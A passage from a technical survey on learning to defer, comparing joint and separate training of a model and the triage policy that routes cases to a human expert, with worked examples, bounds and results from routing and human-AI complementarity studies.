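The classifier is limited to a single cut-off, with one label on each side. The best cut-off for working alone lies between clusters 1 and 2. It misclassifies only cluster 4, for an error rate of 20 percent. Sending cluster 4 to the expert lowers this to 10 percent, and no policy can do better with this classifier. A cut-off between clusters 3 and 4 is worse alone, with an error rate of 30 percent. But all its errors are in cluster 1, where the expert is always right, so sending that cluster to the expert removes every error. The example counts only right and wrong answers, so the problem can arise even without a smooth loss.

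*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) therefore recommends focusing a model's limited capacity where it helps most, for example on cases that people find hard. The paper compares joint with separate training on classifying galaxies and detecting the spread of breast cancer. Joint training helped most when the model had limited capacity. It also helped more when one kind of error was more serious than another, since the model then had to prioritise which errors to avoid. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proves bounds on how much worse separate training can perform than joint training. These bounds shrink as the model class becomes richer.

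A model can also waste capacity on cases that neither it nor the expert can get right. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (2024) describes a way to train a small language model that can pass cases to a larger one. The training loss ignores tokens (the small pieces of text that such models predict) that both models get wrong. This leaves the small model more capacity for tokens it can learn.

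### When the expert sees the model's mistakes

A model can neglect the expert's cases without harm only if its answers on them have no effect. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) studies a setting where those answers do have an effect, because a person makes every final decision after seeing the model's recommendation. In the paper's account of human behaviour, people follow their own judgment when they are confident. When they are not, they follow the model with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. A model that neglected those cases would lose people's trust, and they would ignore its advice when they need it.

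Amin and colleagues therefore train two models, one to agree with people where they are confident and one to be accurate where they are not, and choose between them for each case. Each is less accurate alone than a model trained for solo accuracy, but together they raised the human-AI team's accuracy by up to 9 percent over that model. The teams were simulated using data on real people's accuracy and confidence, so the result depends on whether people extend and withdraw trust as the simulation assumes.

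## What happens when a triage policy made for one model is run with another?

A triage policy that is optimal for one model can leave another model with the cases it predicts worst. This can happen whenever a team replaces the model but keeps the old policy. In a simulation, Okati and colleagues compare *matched pairs*, in which a model runs with its own optimal policy, with *mismatched pairs*, in which it runs with a policy made for another model. With its own policy, a model trained for triage beats the full-automation model, but with the full-automation model's policy it does worse.

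### Four losses from one simulation

The simulation uses the 72 artificial cases from the previous section. Okati and colleagues draw each x at random and take its true value from the curve S_θ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−θx)), which is steeper for larger θ. The true θ varies across ranges of x, while each model has a single θ. The expert's answer is the true value plus random noise with mean zero, so the noise variance is the expert's expected squared error.

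| Stretch of x | True curve | Expert's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1.5 | gentle (θ = 1) | 0.008 |
| −1.5 to 0 | steep (θ = 5) | 0.001 |
| 0 to 1.5 | gentle (θ = 1) | 0.004 |
| 1.5 to 3 | steep (θ = 5) | 0.002 |

Okati and colleagues trained one model for full automation (b = 0) and another for triage with no limit on the expert's share (b = 1). They report four losses:

| Model | Triage policy | System loss |
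|---|---|---|
| Full-automation | none | 0.0053 |
| Full-automation | its own | 0.0020 |
| Trained for triage | made for the full-automation model | 0.0031 |
| Trained for triage | its own | 0.0009 |

Training a model for triage lowers the loss by 0.0011 when each model is run with its own triage policy. Running the new model with the old model's policy then raises the loss by 0.0022, twice as much. A team that installed the new model but kept the old policy would see its loss rise from 0.0020 to 0.0031.

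Okati and colleagues explain that the model learned to work well only on the cases that its own policy leaves to it. The model trained for triage must lie close to the gentle curve, because a model on the steep curve would leave the gentle stretches to the experts, whose errors there would add about 0.003 to the system loss. The best full-automation curve lies between the gentle and steep curves, at a θ of about 1.9.

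At x = 2, the true value is almost exactly 1. The full-automation model predicts about 0.98, which is closer than the expert usually gets, so its policy assigns the case to the model. But the model trained for triage predicts only 0.88, and its squared error of 0.014 is seven times the expert's. At x = 1, the true value is 0.73 and the full-automation model predicts 0.87, so its policy assigns the case to the expert, although the model trained for triage would have been almost exactly right. These two kinds of mistake each account for roughly half of the extra error.

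The stated curves and noise imply expected losses of about 0.010, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.001, in the order of the table. The first is nearly twice the published value, and the random draw of 72 points is unlikely to explain the gap, but the four losses rank in the same order as the published ones. This simulation is the only test of a mismatched pair that Okati and colleagues report, so it does not show how often a mismatch increases the loss in practice, or by how much.

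### The cost of a mismatch

A short calculation gives the cost for any model and policy. Let m be the model in use, π_m its optimal policy, and π′ the policy that actually runs. Suppose first that there is no limit on the expert's share. Only the saving from triage, E[π(x) · Δ_m(x)], depends on the policy, so the mismatch costs

L(π′, m) − L(π_m, m) = E[(π_m(x) − π′(x)) · Δ_m(x)]

Cases on which the two policies agree add nothing. If only π_m sends a case to the expert, Δ_m(x) is positive and the case adds Δ_m(x). If only π′ does, Δ_m(x) is negative or zero and the case adds −Δ_m(x). Both amounts equal |Δ_m(x)|, so

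cost = E[|Δ_m(x)| · 1[π_m(x) ≠ π′(x)]]

where 1[…] equals 1 when the policies disagree and 0 otherwise. This has the same form as the result of Jitkrittum and colleagues for a fixed price per referral.

Suppose that π′ is the optimal policy for another model, m′. The expert's loss is the same in Δ_m(x) and Δ_m′(x), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other, leaving the gap between the two models' expected losses on x. Ties aside, the policies disagree only where one difference is positive and the other is negative. Zero then lies between them, so |Δ_m(x)| cannot exceed the size of the gap. The mismatch therefore increases the expected loss by at most the average gap between the two models' losses, counted only over the cases where the policies disagree.

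If two models have similar losses on every case, a triage policy made for one can be used with the other with little increase in loss, even if the policies made for each would often assign cases differently. The same average loss is not enough, because the two models may make their errors on different cases.

The same reasoning applies if the model stays the same and the expert changes, except that the gap is now between the two experts' losses. An expert's performance can change quickly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study in which radiologists' specificity fell from 82.74 to 71.70 percent within a morning.

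### Swapping policies in the three-group example

The policies for c = 0.5 and c = 1 differ only on group B, which is half of all posts. The first policy leaves B to the model, and the second sends it to the expert. The squared error on B is 0 for the model with c = 0.5, 0.06 for the expert and 0.25 for the model with c = 1.

| Model | Policy made for | System loss | Cost of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
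| c = 0.5 | c = 0.5 | 0.0750 | – |
| c = 0.5 | c = 1 | 0.1050 | 0.50 · 0.06 = 0.030 |
| c = 1 | c = 1 | 0.0425 | – |
| c = 1 | c = 0.5 | 0.1375 | 0.50 · 0.19 = 0.095 |

Changing only the policy turns the best pair into the worst, with a loss of 0.1375. That is higher than the loss of the full-automation model alone (0.125) or the expert alone (0.1175), so the team would do better without triage.

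The two increases in loss from swapping the policies add up to 0.125, which is the 0.25 gap between the models' losses on B multiplied by B's share of the posts. Without a budget limit, the increases add up this way for any two models, because where their policies disagree, the expert's loss lies between the two models' losses and divides the gap into two parts. One part is the increase from running the first model with the second model's policy, and the other is the increase from running the second model with the first's.

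Which model the mismatch hurts more depends on how the expert's loss compares with the models' losses. Here the expert is nearly as good on B as c = 0.5, so the mismatch raises the loss of c = 1 more. If the expert's squared error on B were 0.20 instead of 0.06, the policies would stay the same, but the mismatch would add only 0.025 to the loss of c = 1 and 0.10 to the loss of c = 0.5.

### With a budget

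When the expert can take at most a share b of the cases, the optimal policy compares Δ_m(x) with the threshold t instead of zero. To get the cost, subtract t from the difference and add it back separately:

cost = E[(π_m(x) − π′(x)) · (Δ_m(x) − t)] + t · (E[π_m(x)] − E[π′(x)])

The first term works as before, with t in the place of zero. In the second, E[π_m(x)] can be replaced by b, because the optimal policy uses the whole budget whenever t is above zero. So for any policy π′ within the budget,

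cost = E[|Δ_m(x) − t| · 1[π_m(x) ≠ π′(x)]] + t · (b − E[π′(x)])

The last term is a penalty for expert time that π′ leaves unused. If π_m splits a tied group at random, the cases in that group lie exactly at t and add nothing to the first term.

In the example, the policy for c = 0.5 never sends more than group A, because the expert is worse than that model on everything else. Running c = 1 with this policy therefore gives the same loss however much time the expert has:

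| Budget | c = 1 with its own policy | c = 1 with the policy for c = 0.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.0900 | 0.1375 | 0.0475 |
| 75% or more | 0.0425 | 0.1375 | 0.0950 |

At 25 percent, both policies send exactly group A, so there is no mismatch, although c = 1 is a poor choice of model at that budget. At 50 percent, the model's own policy would also send half of B. Every post in B lies at the threshold of 0.19, so the increase in loss comes entirely from the unused half of the budget, a quarter of all posts, and equals 0.19 · 0.25 = 0.0475.

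If both policies use the whole budget, only the ranking of the cases matters. Suppose one model's loss is higher than another's by exactly 0.1 on every case. The cases then rank the same for both models, so under a tight budget the models can share a policy without increasing either one's loss. Without a limit, their policies may still differ on cases where the expert's loss falls between the two models' losses.

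### Routers that work with other models

Language-model routers, which act as the triage policy, sometimes transfer well. *RouteLLM* (2024) takes routers trained to choose between one strong and one weak model and uses them with a new pair without retraining. With Claude 3 Opus as the strong model and Claude 3 Sonnet as the weak one, the best router gained 80 percent of Opus's advantage over Sonnet by sending it 36 percent of the questions, while random routing had to send 72 percent. The routers may transfer because questions that are hard for one weak model tend to be hard for others, so the ranking of questions is similar across pairs. However, none of these general-purpose models was trained to neglect the questions that the other would answer. The comparison also doesn't show how much performance is lost to the mismatch, since measuring that would require a router trained for the new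 pair.

*Harnessing Adaptive Topology Representations for Zero-Shot Graph Question Answering* (2025) compares a model's own router with routers made for other models, though in a different task. Its routers choose how to represent a graph before a model answers questions about it. GPT-4o was 0.6 percentage points less accurate with Gemini 2.5 Pro's router than with its own, while Gemini was 0.2 points more accurate with GPT-4o's. Gemini's gain means that its own router was not the most accurate one possible, but its answers also became longer, so the switch may have traded brevity for accuracy.

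A transfer can also fail because the new model changes the router's inputs. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) found that routers transferred well among three fine-tuned versions of a small language model, OLMo-2-1B, but not between those versions and the base model. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning creates an internal representation that the base model lacks. A triage policy that takes the model's confidence as an input could fail in a similar way, because the same confidence score may mean something different for the new model. A policy that uses only x avoids this problem, but it can still make the wrong choices for the new model.

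### Why a specialised model depends more on its policy

Bad triage usually increases the loss more for a specialised model, which is trained to do well only on the cases it keeps, even if a particular swap increases it little. The worst policy sends the expert the cases that the best policy would leave to the model, and leaves the rest to the model. By the formula without a budget, the two policies differ in loss by E[|Δ_m(x)|], the average size of the loss difference over all cases. This is 0.0925 for c = 0.5 and 0.4075 for c = 1, mostly because c = 1 has a squared error of 1 on group A.

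The same averages can be used to calculate how accurate the policy has to be. Suppose that each post has the same chance ε of being wrongly assigned between the model and the expert. The system loss is then 0.075 + 0.0925ε for c = 0.5 and 0.0425 + 0.4075ε for c = 1, so the specialised model is better only while ε is below about 10 percent. Real policies make more of their mistakes near the threshold, where mistakes add little loss, so they could misroute a larger share of posts before the advantage disappeared.

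Amin and colleagues give a more optimistic account of a related problem, in which a router chooses between two specialised models. They state a lower bound on the gain over a single model that stays positive even when the router chooses at random. A counterexample shows that this bound is wrong. Suppose half of the cases have a true value of 0 and half a true value of 1, one model always outputs 0, the other always outputs 1, and people are always right. Perfect routing gives a loss of 0. The best single constant model outputs 0.5 and has a loss of 0.25. A random router picks the wrong model half the time, for a loss of 0.5. Under the bound, the specialised models should beat the single model by at least 0.125, but their loss is 0.25 higher. They do better only if the router is wrong on less than a quarter of the cases.

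The most drastic change of policy is to remove the expert. In the three-group example, this raises the loss for c = 0.5 from 0.075 to 0.125, and for c = 1 from 0.0425 to 0.375. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) warn of this danger in fraud detection, where analysts might review the most difficult 5 percent of purchases. If the analysts are suddenly unavailable, a specialised model must decide cases that its training ignored. Leitão and colleagues call such systems brittle and suggest research on separate training as an alternative, but give no measurements.

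The damage also depends on how many cases the experts normally take. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) describes a system that looks for animals in wildlife photographs and sent people 1,297 of about 150,000 test images from the Serengeti. The model was right on 97.8 percent of the images it kept but only 57.7 percent of those it sent to people, where always answering "empty" would have been right 53.5 percent of the time. Without human reviewers, the model would have misclassified about 550 of these images, or less than 0.4 percent of the whole set. By contrast, the best pair in the three-group example sends 75 percent of the posts to the expert.

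Amin and colleagues compared an image-classification model trained to complement people with one trained in the ordinary way. When simulated people made the final decisions with the models' advice, accuracy was 70.0 percent with the complementary model and 69.1 percent with the ordinary one. When the models decided alone, the complementary model was right on 61.0 percent of the images and the ordinary one on 69.9 percent. Since the complementary model's advantage with a person is less than one percentage point and its disadvantage without one is almost nine, we can roughly estimate that the ordinary model would be the better choice if the model had to decide alone on more than about 9 percent of the images, chosen at random.

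## When does training the model alone cost nothing?

A model trained to work alone loses less performance if the expert leaves or someone installs the wrong triage policy. Sometimes this protection does not increase the system loss, because no other pair of model and policy would have a lower one. That happens when one model in the class is best on every case. It also happens when the expert is no better than any model in the class on any case, which is a much stricter condition than it first appears.

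### One model that is best on every case

Suppose the model class contains a model m̄ whose expected loss on every case x is no higher than that of any other model m in the class, and let π be any triage policy.

1. Since 1 − π(x) is never negative, (1 − π(x)) · E[ℓ(m̄(x), y) | x] ≤ (1 − π(x)) · E[ℓ(m(x), y) | x] for every x.
2. Averaging over all cases and adding the expert's loss, which is the same for both models, gives L(π, m̄) ≤ L(π, m).

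So m̄ is the best model under every policy, including full automation, whatever the budget and however good the expert. If ordinary training succeeds, it therefore finds m̄ or a model that is equally good on practically every case, leaving only the policy to fit. Proposition 4 of Okati and colleagues does not apply here, because the gradient of the loss at m̄ is zero on every case.

In the three-group example, m̄ would have to output 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C, which a single constant cannot do. For classification, Charusaie and colleagues prove the result when the model class contains the classifier that gives the most probable label on every case. For regression with squared error, the ideal model outputs the conditional mean, E[y | x]. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the requirement that the class contain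 this model "weak realizability". It is weak because the model may still make errors, as long as nobody could avoid them using x alone.

The class of models matters in an example where a classifier must separate 35 points with help from a human who is always right. The straight line that does best alone gets 24 points right, and it must hand 20 points to the human for the two together to get 34 right. Another straight line gets only 21 right alone but reaches 34 by handing over 15. If the class also allows curved boundaries, ordinary training finds a classifier that is best under any policy for choosing which points to hand over.

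The expert can still help when training the model alone loses nothing. A radiologist who has read the patient's records, for example, can outperform the best possible model that sees only the X-ray. Charusaie and colleagues point out that with a rich model class, the model can be trained without knowing the expert's performance, but the triage policy still depends on that performance.

### An expert who is never better

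If the expert is no better than the full-automation model m₀ on any case, the optimal policy for m₀ is to hand over nothing. But when the model class is limited, the expert can still be useful, and training the model separately can give a result far from optimal.

If the expert's expected squared errors in the three-group example are instead 0.26 on A, 0.02 on B and 0.26 on C, the expert is worse on every group than the full-automation model (c = 0.5), whose errors are 0.25, 0 and 0.25. Separate training therefore leaves every case to the model, with a loss of 0.125. But a model that outputs 1 and leaves A and B to this expert has a loss of 0.25 · 0.26 + 0.50 · 0.02 = 0.075. Even if the expert can take only a quarter of the posts, a model with c = 2/3 that hands over A has a loss of about 0.107.

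With c = 1, the model gains 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.0625 on C, the posts it keeps, while the expert loses 0.25 · 0.01 + 0.50 · 0.02 = 0.0125 on A and B, the posts it takes over. The total improvement is therefore 0.0625 − 0.0125 = 0.05.

Full automation is best if no model in the class is ever worse than the expert on any case. Replacing the expert with the model m on the cases handed over then never raises the loss, so L(π, m) is at least the loss of m alone, which is at least the loss of m₀ alone. Few real experts are that bad, since most classes contain some very bad models. More realistically, full automation is also best if m₀ is the best model in its class on every case and the expert is never better than m₀.

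### Do experts still add accuracy to strong models?

As models improve, there may be no cases left on which the expert is better. Average accuracy cannot show whether this has happened. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of cases and an expert on 60 percent. If each has the same chance of being right on every case, no triage policy can beat 80 percent. But suppose the model is always wrong on a recognisable fifth of the cases and right on the rest, while the expert is always right on that fifth and right half the time elsewhere. The averages are the same, but sending that fifth to the expert raises accuracy to 100 percent.

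Counting the cases where the expert was right and the model wrong also does not show whether deferring to the expert would help. In the first of these two scenarios, if their errors are independent, the expert is right and the model wrong on 0.6 · 0.2 = 12 percent of cases. Someone who knew the answers could choose whichever of the two was right and score 92 percent. But a triage policy must choose based on x alone, and for every x the model is more likely to be right.

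In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of them about overseeing AI systems, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Groups of three people, answering by plurality vote, were right on 62.5 percent of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent. The groups were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent, so picking the right answer whenever either had it would score 78.0 percent.

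Real routing rules did not achieve this gain. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and type of human help, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources. Even that overstates how well the rules perform, because Shi and colleagues picked the best one by its test results. Some combinations did gain, and a policy with better information might do better. The 12.7 percent is also not typical of AI use, since the team chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

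In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found even less room for human help. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9 percent of 952 test questions correctly, while the majority vote of a few lay raters was correct on 49.9 percent. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions. The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent, but the study was too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

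The results by source are more relevant to a triage policy. The model did better than people on seven of the eight sources of questions. On the eighth, which tests the ability to spot a hidden agenda in a conversation, people got 50 of 60 questions right and the model got 49. Sending that whole source to people would add one correct answer across all 952 questions. Sending people the questions where the model was least confident would not help either. On 122 such test questions, the model was right 37.7 percent of the time and unaided people 28.4 percent.

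These raters were members of the public, however, and Xu and colleagues warn that the results might be very different for specialists answering questions that need specialist knowledge. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven studies with clinicians, most of which used simulated AI advice. In one, radiologists classified knee scans, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their first answers were right in 76 percent of 1,548 readings, and the AI was right in 80 percent. In 223 readings, though, the radiologists were right and the AI was wrong.

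The clinicians did not take advantage of this in their final decisions. When they overruled the AI, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, and their final accuracy was 77 percent. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians on average, the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. In the other three, the final decisions were more accurate than both the AI's and the clinicians' first answers, most clearly for spinal X-rays, where accuracy rose from 79 to 88 percent. Because the clinicians decided when to overrule the AI, the results do not show what a well-fitted triage policy would have achieved.

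An expert can also add less when their errors are similar to the model's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. On a large set of forecasting questions, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.96. If two forecasters make nearly the same error on each question, it hardly matters who answers. The correlation was only 0.22 on forecasts of social science experiments, so how much an expert can add also depends on the task.

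These studies show that lay people often have little to add that current routing rules can find. They don't rule out that experts do better than the model on some kinds of cases. Ruling that out would require estimating, for recognisable kinds of cases, the difference in loss between the model and the experts who would do the work.

### How large can the cost be?

Most systems fall between these conditions, because the model class has limits and the expert is better on some cases. Charusaie and colleagues relate how much separate training hurts performance to the flexibility of the model class, H, and of the policy class, R. They measure flexibility by the *VC dimension*, d, which is the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers that put a single cut-off on a line, with either label on either side, can label two points in all four ways.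 They cannot label three points "violation, harmless, violation", so their VC dimension is 2.

Their Theorem 1 concerns the gap in error rate between separate and joint training, for two labels and no budget limit:

1/(d(H) + 1) ≤ gap ≤ d(R)/d(H)

If d(H) is 1,000 and d(R) is 10, for example, the gap is between about 0.1 and 1 percentage point. This range is for unlimited data and perfect training, so the gap comes only from ignoring the expert.

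A small case shows where the lower figure comes from. Both the classifier and the policy use a single cut-off, and the posts fall into three groups in order along one feature:

| Group | Share of posts | True label | Best classifier alone | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | violation | right | right |
| 2 | 34% | harmless | right | right |
| 3 | 32% | violation | wrong | wrong |

The classifier must get at least one group wrong, and ordinary training makes that the smallest group. The expert is wrong on that group too, so no policy for sending cases to the expert can bring the error rate below 32 percent. Joint training puts the cut-off between groups 2 and 3, which gets both of them right, and sends group 1 to the expert, so the error rate is zero. As the three shares become equal, the gap between the two error rates approaches one third, which is 1/(2 + 1).

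To define the gap in the theorem, Charusaie and colleagues first find, for each pair of classes, the data and expert that make the gap from separate training largest. They then take the pair, among all those with the given VC dimensions, for which this worst gap is smallest. The upper limit therefore applies only to the best pair with those dimensions, and a team's own pair may have a larger gap.

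The proof of the upper limit uses a strange class, in which models may answer "1" on at most d(H) individual cases and must answer "0" everywhere else, and policies may hand over at most d(R) cases. Separate training puts the "1" answers where they are worth most. The expert can make at most d(R) of them redundant, and the least valuable d(R) out of d(H) answers cannot be worth more than d(R)/d(H) in total. With continuous features, where no single case has any weight, a policy limited to d(R) cases hands over practically nothing.

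The lower limit does not hold for every class. One exception is the class of models that may choose any label on d particular posts but must answer "harmless" on all others. Its VC dimension is d, but it contains a model that is best in the class on every post, so training the model alone adds no error, whatever the data. Because the theorem takes the smallest gap among classes of each size, this example brings the gap down to zero. The published proof needs d(H) + 1 cases where the class can fit any d(H) of them but not all of them at once. Cut-offs and straight lines meet that requirement, and for them the worst case is at least as bad as the formula gives.

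Charusaie and colleagues also tested the trend on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. Their simulated expert was perfect on five classes and guessed at random on the other five. The accuracy advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier, a simple image network, and kept the policy network the same size.

That fits the idea that larger models sacrifice less, but it could also be because larger classifiers usually leave less error after separate training, which limits how much joint training can gain. The two methods also used different training losses and different ways of choosing cases, so the test did not isolate the effect of ignoring the expert.

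### A limit for the model at hand

In regression, the cost has a limit that applies to the actual model instead of the best class of its size. Let m̂ be a separately trained model and π̂ its optimal policy, and let m* and π* be the best pair within the budget. Running m̂ with π* cannot do better than running it with π̂. And m̂ with π* differs from the best pair only on the cases that π* leaves to the model, where m* cannot beat the conditional mean. With squared error, it follows that

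L(π̂, m̂) − L(π*, m*) ≤ E[(1 − π*(x)) · (m̂(x) − E[y | x])²]

The right-hand side is the model's avoidable error on those cases, which excludes noise in y that no model can predict from x. In the original three-group example, the best pair leaves only group C to the model, so the limit for c = 0.5 is 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.0625. The actual gap is 0.075 − 0.0425 = 0.0325.

Li and colleagues prove a related bound that allows for an imperfect policy when each referral adds a fixed amount to the loss. The system's loss exceeds the best possible by at most the average squared distance between the model and the conditional mean, plus the average error in estimating the model's own loss on each case. They call ordinary training on all the data "no-rejection learning". It is *consistent*, meaning that its loss approaches the best possible as data accumulate, if the model class contains the conditional mean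 and training converges to it. For the whole system to be consistent, the policy's estimates of the model's loss must also converge.

Ignoring the expert during training can even help. Li and colleagues prove that training the model together with the rule that sends cases to the expert can settle on a pair that no small change improves, although a better pair exists. If the model starts out badly on an easy group of cases, those cases may go to the expert, and the model then stops training on them and never learns to predict them well. Ordinary training keeps using those cases, so the model can still improve on them.

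Their experiments give separate training some support. On eight public datasets with a fixed penalty per referral, an ordinary neural network trained separately did better than several joint methods, including that of Okati and colleagues. Part of its advantage may come from its flexible referral policy, which estimated the network's loss on a new case from its losses on similar past cases. When referrals were capped at about 30 percent, the results were mixed. For concrete strength, the average squared error on the cases the model kept was 33.4 with separate training and 45.2 with the better joint version. For aircraft wing noise, it was 6.1 with separate training and 4.9 with the better joint version.

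### Expert answers are scarcer than labels

Any disadvantage of separate training also has to be weighed against the extra data it can use. A platform may have a million posts with agreed labels, but only a few thousand that a particular moderator has judged independently. Separate training can fit the model to all the labelled posts and needs the moderator's answers only for the policy. Joint training in its basic form needs both the label and the moderator's answer for every post it uses.

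Proposition 1 of Charusaie and colleagues compares guarantees for separate and joint training when n_l cases have expert answers and n_u do not. It assumes that the model class contains the best possible classifier, so separate training has no built-in disadvantage. Each guarantee limits how far the system's error can exceed the best possible, with one term for learning the model and others for learning the policy. The policy terms depend on n_l with either method, but the model term depends on n_u with separate training and on n_l with joint training.

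That term is the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, which measures how well its models can fit random labels on n cases. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 1,000 posts that have expert answers and 100,000 that don't, the term would be about ten times smaller for separate training. The proposition compares upper limits, so it does not prove that separate training always performs better under these conditions.

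Charusaie and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the share of images with expert answers, with ten trials at each setting. Separate training did better than joint training when most images had no expert answer. A third method first trained the network to predict the labels of the images without expert answers, then trained it jointly on the rest. It did better than plain joint training, but still did worse than separate training when few images had expert answers. So the advantage of separate training did not come only from using the extra images.

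Practical joint training can need even more data because it usually minimises a surrogate loss. For one common surrogate, the number of cases the guarantee requires grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable excess error. Halving ε then multiplies that number by about sixteen instead of four.

One remedy is to choose which cases the expert answers. Charusaie and colleagues propose a method that keeps a list of every rule for the expert's mistakes that fits the answers so far, and has the expert answer only cases on which these rules disagree. It then uses the remaining rules to predict where the expert would err, and trains the model and policy together. Suppose a moderator is reliable on posts below a certain length and unreliable above it. Each answer about a post in the middle of the remaining range halves that range, so ten answers locate the cutoff to within about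 a thousandth of the original range.

In general, the number of expert answers needed grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. But the proof assumes that one of the candidate rules predicts the expert's mistakes perfectly and that some pair of model and policy makes no errors. In a simulation that met these conditions, the method needed fewer expert answers than the other methods to reach a similar error. Real moderators are less predictable, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

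### What this implies for very large models

Charusaie and colleagues trained small image networks, and Li and colleagues used small regression problems. Any conclusion about very large models is therefore an inference.

A large model with plenty of data may be nearly as good as possible on every case. If its remaining errors are mostly noise, such as disagreement among raters about satire, training it alone should do almost no harm. Size alone does not guarantee this. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 percent of the items in the study by Shi and colleagues, which accepted only tasks whose labels were at least 90 percent accurate. Wrong labels can therefore explain at most about 10 of those points, leaving roughly 25 points of error that a better model could in principle avoid.

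Training the model alone may do no harm if the model is large enough to fit the expert's cases without doing worse on its own. But limited data, computing time and money for labels can still force a choice between the two sets of cases. A team that can pay for 10,000 new labels might do better to use them all on posts the model will handle itself, even if the model has spare capacity.

A team can test this by training a second copy of its model only on the cases its current policy leaves to the model. If the copy does better than the original on new cases of that kind, training the model to work alone has made it worse at the cases it handles. If the copy does no better, the team has no reason to specialise the model under the current policy, although a different model might still be better under a different division of the work, as happened when c moved from 0.5 to 1.

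## How can a model and its triage policy be trained together?

One way to train a model and its triage policy together is to alternate between retraining the model on the cases it keeps and refitting the policy to the new model. Okati and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. Other methods build the policy into the loss, so that a single training run fits both. They either let the policy take values between 0 and 1 or treat "hand this case to the expert" as an extra label. None of these methods is sure to find the best pair of model and policy, and even for linear models there is probably no fast method that always does.

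### Alternating between the model and the policy

The algorithm begins with full automation and then repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the expert's loss from the model's loss on every training case, and rank the cases by the result. The model keeps the share 1 − b of cases with the lowest differences, or every case on which it beats the expert, if there are more of those.
2. Train the model further by gradient descent, using only the cases it keeps.

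The ranking adds little computing time because the program sorts only the small batch it is about to train on. After the last round, a second network learns to predict from x alone which cases the expert should take.

Each round of training improves the model under a fixed triage policy, then switches to the policy that is optimal for the improved model. These are the last two steps in Okati and colleagues' proof of Proposition 4. Their Proposition 6 shows that the system loss falls in every round, provided the learning rate α is below 1/Λ, where Λ limits how fast the gradient can change. Each gradient step then lowers the loss by at least α/2 times the squared length of the gradient.

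The strict decrease in the proposition holds only while the gradient on the kept cases is nonzero. The proof also uses the exact gradient over all cases. In practice, training estimates the gradient from small random batches, so a single noisy step can raise the loss.

Theorem 7 limits how far the final loss can be from the best possible. It assumes that each round trains the model to its minimum and that the loss on each case is convex in the parameters. For each unit that the parameters move, the gradient must change by at least Λ_min and at most Λ_max, and the loss by at most H. The final gap is then at most

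4H²Λ_max / (Λ_min² · (1 − b)²)

The factor 1/(1 − b)² is 4 when the expert can take half of the cases, 25 at 80 percent and 100 at 90 percent. At b = 1 there is no limit. The factor grows because the model may keep only a share 1 − b of the cases, and a loss over fewer cases constrains the parameters less.

Even with a small budget, however, the theorem does not distinguish the algorithm's output from any other model in the class, because every model meets the bound. Under the theorem's assumptions, no gradient is longer than H, so the gradients at two parameter settings differ by at most 2H. They also differ by at least Λ_min times the distance between the settings, so that distance is at most 2H/Λ_min. Under the same policy, the losses of any two models then differ by at most H · 2H/Λ_min = 2H²/Λ_min. This is at most half of the theorem's bound, since Λ_max is at least as large as Λ_min.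 An untrained model with its own optimal policy would therefore also meet the bound. In the three-group example, the bound is 8/(1 − b)², although no loss can exceed 1.

### Where alternation stops

With no budget limit, alternation in the three-group example begins at c = 0.5. The expert takes group A, and the best constant for the remaining posts is 2/3. At c = 2/3 the expert is still better only on A, so the policy does not change and the algorithm stops. The loss is 0.0542, compared with 0.0425 for the best pair of model and policy.

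In the best pair, the expert handles group B. But at c = 2/3 the model's squared error on B is only 0.028, less than half of the expert's 0.06, so the policy assigns B to the model. The model then continues to train on B, which prevents its error there from rising above the expert's.

Other starting points lead elsewhere:

| Starting value of c | Expert's groups at the start | Final c | System loss |
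|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.22 | B and C | 0 | 0.1050 |
| 0.22 to 0.26 | all three | unchanged | 0.1175 |
| 0.26 to 0.45 | A and C | 2/3 | 0.0542 |
| 0.45 to 0.74 | A | 2/3 | 0.0542 |
| above 0.74 | A and B | 1 | 0.0425 |

In the second row, the expert is better than the untrained model on every group, so the model keeps no posts and learns nothing. Starting from full automation avoids this. However, Okati and colleagues' pseudocode ranks even the first batch with the untrained model, so the random initial parameters can affect the result.

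A designer can run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the model and policy that do best together on validation data. This works well with one parameter, but with millions of parameters, a few random starts cover very little of the space and may all miss the best pair.

### Ranking by labels that the policy cannot see

The ranking in step 1 uses the true value and the expert's answer for each training case, but the final policy can use neither. Alternation can therefore do harm when cases that look alike have different true values.

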